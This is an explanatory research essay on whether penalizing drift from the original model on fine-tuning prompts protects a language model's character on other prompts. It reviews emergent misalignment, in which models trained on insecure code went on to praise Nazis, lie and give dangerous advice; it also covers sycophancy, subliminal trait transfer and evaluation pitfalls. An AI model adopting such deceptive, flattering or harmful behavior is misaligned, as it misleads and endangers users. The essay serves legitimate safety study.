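# Why regularizing toward the original model on task inputs may not protect character elsewhere

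## Fine-tuning, character and the usual ways of preserving it

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from the text so far, a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a chat model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers $y$ for each prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. A change in the model's behavior is a change in this distribution for at least some prompts.

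Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset and for a particular purpose, such as answering customer complaints or writing code in a company's style. In supervised fine-tuning the dataset $D$ consists of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

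where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the dataset. A desired answer to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the average; one at probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training shifts the weights so that the desired answers become more probable.

The task inputs are the prompts in $D$ and others from the same source. They cover a tiny part of what users type. The loss has no term for any other prompt, but the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so training on the task can change answers on subjects that the dataset doesn't cover.

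### The KL penalty and replay

Developers usually measure how far a model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and only two answers exist, a candid one and a flattering one. The original model (the model before the fine-tuning in question) gives the candid answer probability 0.9 and the flattering one 0.1. After fine-tuning, each has probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

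$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new}) = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

KL divergence is called reverse KL when the new model comes first and forward KL when the original does. The two differ sharply when the new model has picked up an answer that the original almost never gave. If the original probability of flattery is lowered to 0.001 and the new model's stays at 0.5, reverse KL rises to 2.76 while forward KL reaches only 0.69. Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to a new bad habit, while forward KL responds mainly to the loss of old, common answers.

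Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this family of training methods, describes a KL penalty against a frozen copy of an earlier model as the most popular way of keeping a model from drifting. Added to the supervised loss, it looks like this:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

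Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, often called the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so in practice the training code samples an answer from the model being trained and takes the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it.

The penalty is averaged over a set of prompts $S$, so a prompt outside $S$ adds nothing to it, however much the model's answer to that prompt has changed. $S$ is usually the set of task inputs, which are already at hand during training. But these are the prompts where the developer wants the answers to change. A penalty strong enough to freeze the model there would also prevent it from learning the task, so $\lambda$ is always a compromise between learning the task and preserving old behavior on prompts where preserving it was never quite the aim.

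Replay, the other common method, mixes examples of the behavior to be kept into the fine-tuning data. If $R$ is the set of such examples and $\gamma$ their weight, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

An early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. Lambert recounts that its developers added a term of this form over documents from the original training corpus, because training on human preferences had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks. For chat models, the replayed examples are more often conversations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer user prompts from a public dataset of requests for help, then mixed the resulting conversations with harmful training data.

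The two methods are more similar than they look. If the original model wrote the answers in $R$, the replay term equals forward KL on the prompts in $R$ plus the entropy of the original model's answers, which training cannot change. Replaying a model's own old answers therefore penalizes departures from the original model on a chosen list of prompts, as the explicit penalty does. The two methods use different lists of prompts and opposite directions of the KL.

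### What counts as character, and how researchers measure it

Character here means the dispositions a model shows across many subjects, such as honesty, harmlessness or a tendency to flatter, which papers often call the model's persona. It covers more than refusing harmful requests. Lambert prints answers from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, that researchers fine-tuned toward different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all decline, but in very different tones. Character can also go wrong without anyone intending it. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became so sycophantic that it congratulated a user who said they felt like both a god and a prophet.

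One way to measure a trait is to average the model's internal activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that suppress it, and take the difference as a "persona vector". The position of a new prompt's activations along that vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. Most research on fine-tuning uses a simpler method, which is to ask the model questions, have a second language model grade the answers, and report how often the unwanted behavior occurs.

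Which questions the researchers ask then matters a good deal. The in-domain rate is how often a behavior appears on prompts like the training prompts, and the out-of-domain rate is how often it appears on prompts about other subjects. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice has learned its task, and its character may be intact. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built their benchmark, EMERGE, around this distinction. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviors: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. For each fine-tuned model they discard the items that share a subject with its training data. They then compare the rate $r'$ after fine-tuning with the rate $r$ before it, as a share of the room left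 for getting worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of fine-tuning that spoils character in 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers gave no warning. The resulting model did more than write bad code. On questions that had nothing to do with programming it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model that they fine-tuned on secure code instead did not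 show it, which points to the content of the answers as the cause, since training on code as such left the second model largely unharmed. (Some of the same researchers later described conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt shares features with the bad training data.)

Their test, which has become the standard one, uses eight free-form questions. One asks how to make a quick buck, another offers to grant the model a single wish, and a third is a remark that the user feels bored. Researchers sample many answers to each question, and a judge, originally GPT-4o, gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. The judge can also reply with a label for a refusal or for stray Python code. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold excludes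 gibberish, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains.

The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked those eight after the fact because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model would behave with a user, although even 6% is startling for a model whose training data contained only code.

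Other groups have reproduced the effect, with large differences between models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, but not with correct advice on the same subjects. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large models from Alibaba's Qwen family. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on the insecure code, each with two random seeds, only two became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Size cannot be the only factor, since Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and the effect in eight other models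 on thirteen datasets. One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, perhaps because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

### How far to trust the scores

The percentages in this literature are less exact than they look. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored fixed sets of answers under different rules. For one model, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which judge they used and whether scores exactly at the thresholds counted. For another, trained on bad legal advice, counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 27% to 42%, apparently because the judge often gives round-number scores. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as Betley's team did, removes this jump (the rate is then 32.7% under either rule), but the result still depends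 on the choice of judge. Papers also use different thresholds. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) keeps every answer with a coherence score of at least 30, while most studies use a cutoff of 50.

Small samples also add noise. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer each, so a single bad answer raises the rate of bad answers by 1.4 percentage points. The study treats a model as dangerous only when that rate is above 6%.

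Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the alignment threshold from 20 to 40 and found that at least 96% of its training runs changed in the same direction at every setting, although the average size of the change grew from 1.6 to 6.7 points. Judges can also agree well with people. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge and human raters agreed on 320 answers with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though that study put its harmful examples into the prompt and did no fine-tuning. It seems fair to trust the sign of a difference between two models when one team scored both the same way, but to distrust comparisons of percentages across papers.

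A low alignment score can have causes other than a change of character. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary customer-support dialogues and then asked it whether pushing a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet was safe. The model answered yes. The judge marked the answer as misaligned, but Hao and Andrews attributed it to a lack of knowledge. They also found answers that carried over the style of the training task, such as a story from a fiction-trained model in reply to a serious question. The measured rates of misalignment fell when they described the training data to the judge and told it to set such cases aside. Betley replied in the comments that this matters less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for comparing how much of it two models have. Any test of a penalty or of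 replay has to make that comparison.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless data, using unpopular aesthetic preferences in one experiment and factual answers with a scatological theme in another. Under the standard rule, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% that an earlier study reported after training on insecure code. A rate of around five percent therefore means little without a benign control and a check on capability. EMERGE includes both. Its most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect damage to its general abilities.

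The single rate can miss real changes too. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset that Domingues and colleagues tested, the rate on Betley's eight questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift over their eight behaviors. It was much worse at showing which behaviors had changed, especially deception and sycophancy. Training on insecure code, averaged over their eight models, gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A method that brings the rate to zero may still leave part of the character altered.

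Apparent recovery from misalignment can also be an artifact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to restore the model, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They did reproduce the initial misalignment, so the finding bears mainly on claims that a little good data repairs a model.

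If the insecure-code experiment were repeated with a KL penalty on the task inputs, the penalty would compare the new model with the original only on requests for Python functions. The average would not include prompts from a user who is bored or needs money quickly, although the model answers those prompts with the same weights that the penalty constrains on coding requests. If a model stays close to the original on the task inputs, does it also stay close elsewhere?

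## What the mathematics does and does not guarantee

Regularizing toward the original model on task inputs need not, in general, protect the model's character on other prompts. How far the model can drift on those prompts while the penalty stays small depends on how often they occur among the task inputs, and a one-line inequality gives the limit.

### Averages over different prompts

Write $d(x)$ for the KL divergence between the new and the original model's answers to prompt $x$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of $x$ among the task prompts and $q(x)$ its probability among some other set of prompts, for example everything users type after release. Since $d(x)$ is never negative,

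$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[d(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,d(x) \;\le\; \max_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[d(x)].$$

The penalty keeps the last factor small. Training does not affect the factor before it, the largest density ratio, which can be enormous. If personal questions make up a tenth of what users type but only one in ten million task prompts, the ratio is a million. A task average of 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) then permits an average of 1,000 nats in use.

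Far less than that is enough for a complete change of behavior. Suppose the new model answers every personal question with a reply that the original model gave a probability of one in 485 million. The reverse KL on those questions is 20 nats, but the questions add only 0.000002 nats to the task average, which is too little for a developer watching the penalty during training to notice.

In practice the guarantee is even weaker, because the training code averages over a finite list of prompts. With 6,000 prompts, as in the insecure-code experiment, the chance that any of them is a personal question of this kind is about 0.06%. If a prompt isn't in the list, $p(x)=0$, so the ratio is infinite and the inequality doesn't limit how much the model can change on that prompt.

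Statisticians know this problem from domain adaptation, the study of predictors trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give a small example in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Points lie in a square centered on the origin, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. All the training points come from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, where the rules "upper half" and "left half" give the same labels. A classifier that learns the "left half" rule therefore makes no mistakes in training, but it is wrong on every point in the other two quarters. For a fine-tuned chat model, the correct rule would be "behave like the original", and the two classifiers would be two models with zero penalty on task inputs, one of which has changed character on all prompts outside the task.

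The classical remedy is to weight each training example by its density ratio, so that a rare personal question counts a million times. Johansson and colleagues note that such estimates become very noisy when the ratios are large, and that the method does not apply where the training inputs do not cover the target. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Neither assumption is realistic for coding requests and questions about boredom. Other bounds add a term for how much the right answers differ between the two domains, but according to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), that term can take arbitrary values where the inputs do not overlap. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical account of how pre-training prepares language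 models for later training, assumes the same prompts in both stages and says that different prompts would introduce an additional coefficient for the mismatch.

A guarantee without overlap is possible if the set of candidate models is small enough. For classifiers with two possible outputs, let $R_p(h,h')$ be how often $h$ and $h'$ disagree on inputs from $p$. Johansson and colleagues describe a distance between input distributions, introduced by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, that is the largest gap between $R_p(h,h')$ and $R_q(h,h')$ over all pairs in a set $\mathcal{H}$. It follows at once that

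$$R_q(h,h') \le R_p(h,h') + \sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|R_p(g,g')-R_q(g,g')\right|.$$

If $h$ is the original model and $h'$ the fine-tuned one, a developer would like to have this bound, but it is useless when $\mathcal{H}$ contains everything a large network could compute. $\mathcal{H}$ then includes pairs of models that agree on all coding requests and disagree on everything else, which makes the last term 1. The bound could help only if fine-tuning reached a much smaller set of models, and there are reasons to think it does. The penalty has a definite effect on the task prompts, so we work that out first.

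### The penalty as a softer label

With forward KL the calculation is exact. For one task prompt, let $\hat{y}$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the desired answer (the label). Adding the penalty to the cross-entropy gives

$$-\sum_y \hat{y}(y)\log\pi_\theta(y) + \lambda\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = -(1+\lambda)\sum_y t(y)\log\pi_\theta(y) + \text{const},$$

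$$t(y) = \frac{\hat{y}(y)+\lambda\,\pi_0(y)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The constant depends only on the original model, so training cannot change it. The rest of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy toward a blend of the label and the original model's answers. If the original model gave the desired answer a probability of 2% and $\lambda=1$, the blended target is $(1+0.02)/2$, or 51%. A weak penalty ($\lambda=0.1$) sets the target at 91%, and a strong one ($\lambda=10$) sets it at 11%.

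The method is older than chat models. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used it to adapt speech recognizers when they had little adaptation data. They forced the adapted network's distribution over senones (small units of sound) to stay close to the unadapted network's, which by the same algebra amounts to changing the targets. A recognizer adapted to one speaker is then used on more speech from that speaker, so the inputs under the penalty are much the same as the inputs in use. People may also ask a coding assistant for personal advice, and a penalty applied only on coding prompts doesn't cover those requests.

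By this equivalence, penalized fine-tuning affects character in the same way as fine-tuning on less extreme labels. If the labels contain insecure code, training with $\lambda=1$ still raises the probability of a bad answer from 2% to about 50%. Any mechanism that carries changes from coding to conversation still operates, but on a smaller change.

Reverse KL has no such rewriting, because the new model's probabilities then appear outside the logarithm as well as inside it. One can still find the optimum. If $a_0$ is the original probability of the desired answer and $a$ the new one, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

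$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0} = \frac{1}{\lambda a}.$$

For $a_0=2\%$ and $\lambda=1$, the solution is about 32% under reverse KL, compared with 51% under forward KL. The gap is wider for answers that the original model almost never gave. At an original probability of one in a million, the solution is still 50% under forward KL but only about 9% under reverse KL. So a developer who fears a strange new habit on the task has a good reason to choose reverse KL. However, both calculations apply only to the task prompts.

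### A model with two weights

What a change on the task does elsewhere depends on what the two kinds of prompt share. A toy model makes the dependence explicit. It is an illustration, far too simple to stand for a real network. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two outputs:

$$f_{\text{task}} = sa+b, \qquad f_{\text{else}} = sa.$$

The weight $a$ stands for something that affects both kinds of prompt, such as a general readiness to harm the user, and $b$ for something specific to the task, such as a habit in writing code. The fixed number $s$ sets how strongly the shared weight acts. The original model has $a=b=0$, and training pushes the task output to 1 by gradient descent on $\tfrac12(f_{\text{task}}-1)^2$.

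Each step changes $a$ by $s$ times as much as $b$, so $a=sb$ throughout training, and the output elsewhere is a share $s^2/(s^2+1)$ of the task output. With $s=3$ the share is 90%. The shared weight $a$ produces most of the task output because changing it raises that output more than an equal change in $b$ does, though nothing in the loss favors the shared weight itself.

Now add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}f_{\text{task}}^2$, which punishes departures from the original on the task, or instead a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}f_{\text{else}}^2$, which punishes them elsewhere. With $s=3$ the end points are:

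| Training | $a$ | $b$ | Task output | Output elsewhere | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Task penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 90% |
| Task penalty, $\lambda=9$ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Penalty elsewhere, any $\mu>0$ | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

The task penalty shrinks both outputs by the same factor, so it protects behavior elsewhere only as much as it prevents the model from learning the task. Stopping unpenalized training early would produce the same model. The penalty on inputs elsewhere shifts learning from the shared weight to the task-specific one, and the model still learns the task fully.

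Even here, the task penalty could appear to work. If bad behavior elsewhere became noticeable only above an output of 0.5, a penalty with $\lambda=1$ would keep it from showing up in a test, and a developer might well accept losing half the task effect to get that result.

If the penalty elsewhere is weak, it also protects less well than the table suggests. With $\mu=0.01$, gradient descent first raises both outputs almost as if there were no penalty, and only then shifts the change from $a$ to $b$, about a thousand times more slowly. A developer who stopped once the task loss looked flat would keep most of the spill. The toy also favors this penalty by including a task-specific weight, $b$. Without $b$ the two outputs would be identical, and any protection elsewhere would hold back the task output by the same amount. Large networks probably have plenty of room for task-specific changes,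 but the toy has that room built in, so it can't be evidence that large networks do.

### Why training may stay close anyway

The density-ratio bound covers every model that anyone could write down. Fine-tuning reaches only some of them, since it starts at the original weights and moves them in small steps, each computed from task prompts. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland worked out in 2024 how one such step changes the answers to a different prompt. For a training pair $(x,y)$, another prompt $x'$ and a learning rate $\eta$, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their result as

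$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y) + \text{terms of order } \eta^2.$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss exerts on the model's raw scores at the training prompt, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts raw scores into log-probabilities. The important factor is $\mathcal{K}$, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much the gradients at the two prompts overlap, that is, how many of the weights that matter for $x$ also matter for $x'$. In the toy model, $\mathcal{K}$ is 10 between the task and itself and 9 between the task and elsewhere, and the ratio of the two gives the 90%.

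*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives the same formula and proves that this one-step influence is symmetric. It also reports that Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable as language models are fine-tuned. If that holds widely, a fixed share of spill is a more realistic assumption than it looks.

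Defenders of task penalties have a real argument. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the task outputs with respect to the weights, and suppose the changes are small enough for $J$ to stay constant. Plain gradient descent on task prompts can then change the weights only by $\Delta\theta=J^{\top}c$ for some vector $c$. If the task outputs end up unchanged, then $JJ^{\top}c=0$, which forces $\Delta\theta=0$, so the model would behave as it did before on every input. A model could in principle match the original on coding requests and be corrupt on everything else, but this kind of training would never produce it.

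If the task outputs change even a little, outputs elsewhere can change much more. If the output elsewhere in the toy example were $100a$ instead of $3a$, a change of 0.01 on the task would come with a change of 0.3 elsewhere. Most developers also train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the total change no longer has the form $J^{\top}c$. And fine-tuning usually has to change the task outputs quite a lot to be useful.

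### Subliminal learning

A theorem from research on subliminal learning strengthens the defense. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to it. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too (recounted in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026).

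Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with small open models. They gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained on these examples without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, and sampled 100 answers to each. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained and answered under Qwen's default system prompt, "wolf" appeared in as many as 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When the system prompt named ChatGPT during both training and questioning, the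 figure reached 97.9%.

Cloud's team also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in a few lines. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved to $\theta_0+\Delta$. The student takes one small gradient step toward the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If $J$ now holds the derivatives of the outputs on those inputs, the step is

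$$\delta \propto J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta \propto \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It moves toward the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. The inputs can be numbers or random noise.

The theorem can be applied to a KL penalty by reversing the roles, so that the original model is the teacher and the model in training, displaced from it by $\Delta$, is the student. Close to the original weights, a step on the penalty is proportional to $-J^{\top}J\Delta$, apart from a weighting by the output probabilities that doesn't alter the argument. Such a step reduces the distance to the original weights, so a penalty on coding requests would tend to pull the whole model back toward the original, including the parts that answer personal questions. The theorem's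 main condition, a shared starting point, holds because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the original.

### Where the theorem stops

The weights can move closer to the original model while some behaviors move further from it. Suppose the original model has weights $a=b=0$, the penalized output is $a+b$, another output is $b-2a$, and fine-tuning has moved the weights to $a=0.2$ and $b=1$. A penalty step subtracts 0.12 from each weight. The squared distance to the original weights falls from 1.04 to 0.78, as the theorem guarantees, but the other output rises from 0.6 to 0.72, further from its original value of 0.

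The pull can also be too weak to matter for the behavior in question. Zhang and Chen tested this with small image classifiers that had learned both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They retrained a copy with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped, which gave them a teacher with a hidden fault. The student, another copy of the clean network, learned to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. To predict how much of the fault would come through, they computed the part of the teacher's change in weights that one could reconstruct from the digit outputs,

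$$\Delta_{\text{pub}} = J^{\top}(JJ^{\top}+\epsilon I)^{-1}J\Delta,$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ for numerical stability, and compared its effect on the trouser–sandal confusion with that of the full change.

In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the ratio was practically zero and so was the transfer. In a small fully connected network, the ratio was 0.11, and the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher. Wider networks passed on less, while a simulated quantum circuit, the paper's main interest, passed on 95%. When the student instead matched a set of extra outputs on random noise, nearly all of the teacher's skill transferred, in ordinary networks too. By the same reasoning, a task penalty that held a convolutional network to its old answers on digits would do almost nothing to stop it from confusing trousers with sandals.

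The theorem also covers only a single step, while fine-tuning takes thousands. Evidence from small networks favors the defense on this point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained students to match three meaningless extra outputs of a digit classifier on noise images. Over 100 runs, the students reached an average of 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10%. The imitation gradient pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78% of the steps. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.01, but removing the small part they shared reduced accuracy to 10% without slowing the imitation. The effect of a very weak alignment can evidently add up over many steps. Transfer can still fail if the models are too far apart, and in Zhang and Chen's experiments it declined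 once the teacher had moved far from the starting point.

The evidence from language models is less settled. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction of limited rank to each. They found that subliminal learning peaked at some intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with low-rank training, and only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. They trace it to a steering vector, a single direction added to the model's internal activations, which the student learns from the numbers. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent, the setting closest to the theorem, and found subliminal learning provided the learning rate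 was high.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that did not share starting weights, so the theorem cannot be the whole explanation, but this transfer was far weaker. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

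For character, the most worrying result is probably how much the transfer depended on context. The 50.4% for "wolf" in Nief and colleagues' experiment came from questions asked under the same default system prompt the student had seen in training. The figure for the same student was 12.9% without a system prompt and 19.9% with one that named ChatGPT. Imitation on one kind of prompt had changed the model mostly on prompts that shared some text with it. If a pull toward the original model works the same way, a penalty on coding requests will protect conversations that resemble coding requests and do much less for the rest. The steering-vector account is more encouraging, because a shift in character along one direction for all prompts would also affect the task outputs, where a penalty could oppose it. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two accounts describes a given model.

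### No incentive to keep the old behavior

All of this concerns where training goes from its starting point. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study where it ends up if it runs long enough. Their model is a mixture of two modes of behavior, an old one with weight $\beta$ and a new one with weight $1-\beta$. Both modes are already correct, so training has nothing left to adjust except $\beta$. If the two have no outputs in common, the cross-entropy loss on new data is, up to a constant,

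$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

This is 0.69 when the old mode has half the weight, 0.11 when it has a tenth, and zero when it has none. The theorem extends the result to any two distinct modes, overlapping or not. The loss rises strictly with $\beta$, and the only optimum is to drop the old mode. The model forgets even though it starts with a perfect copy of the old behavior and has enough capacity to keep it.

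For well-separated modes, their formula for the dynamics implies that $\beta$ takes about nine times as long to fall from 10% to 1% as from 50% to 10%, so a short fine-tuning run may leave some of the old mode in place. Replay changes the optimum. The best $\beta$ equals the fraction of training data that comes from the old mode, so 10% of old examples preserves 10% of old behavior. Minimizing reverse KL toward a target that includes the old mode also preserves it. The disturbance to the old mode then shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. This exponential is 0.14 at $\delta = 4$ and 0.0003 at $\delta = 8$.

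The mixture has no prompts, which limits what we can infer from it about character. All its outputs come from a single pool, so the collapse it describes corresponds to what happens on the task prompts, where the developer wanted new behavior anyway. The task loss gives the model no incentive to either keep or change its answer to a question about boredom or money. Whether that answer changes depends on how much the gradients for the question overlap with those for the task. In a model with billions of weights, researchers mostly have to find this out by fine-tuning the model and measuring the effect on both.

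## Does change on the task predict change elsewhere?

Researchers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and plot the change on other prompts against the change on the task. If the points lie close to one curve, a developer can estimate the change elsewhere from task data they already have. Some experiments have found a very close fit and others a poor one. Even a perfect fit would not show whether a penalty that reduces the change on the task also reduces the change elsewhere.

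### Forgetting and KL on the new task

One of the most relevant studies concerns catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with both methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new tasks, supervised fine-tuning lowered the benchmark scores considerably, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

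To find out what predicts the loss, they needed more runs than they could do with a language model, so they used a small image network. They first trained it to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, using 500 images of each. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Including checkpoints saved midway, they had about 500 runs for each of five training methods, and for each run they measured how much accuracy the network had lost on clothing.

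The forward KL between the original and the fine-tuned network, computed only on digits, predicted the loss on clothing with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for) of 0.96. Runs with reinforcement learning and with supervised training lay on the same curve. Reverse KL did nearly as well, at 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the internal activations reached about 0.5. In the language models, KL on the new task predicted forgetting less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

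This is good evidence in favor of task penalties. The digit data contains no clothing, so the density-ratio bound gives no guarantee, but the change on digits still predicted the damage on clothing very well. However, the network was fully connected. The curve might have looked quite different in a convolutional network, where Zhang and Chen found almost no transfer between digits and clothing.

A correlation like this could arise because some runs trained harder than others and changed everything more. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that by training on "oracle" labels, the correct labels closest to the original network's own outputs. Suppose any even label is correct for an even digit, and the original network gives each of the five even labels 16% and spreads the other 20% over the odd ones. Teaching it to answer "0" for every even digit moves it by $\ln(1/0.16)$, or 1.83 nats of reverse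 KL. Teaching it to give each even label 20% is just as accurate but moves it by only $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats. At the same accuracy on the new task, the network trained on oracle labels forgot less than with any other method, including reinforcement learning.

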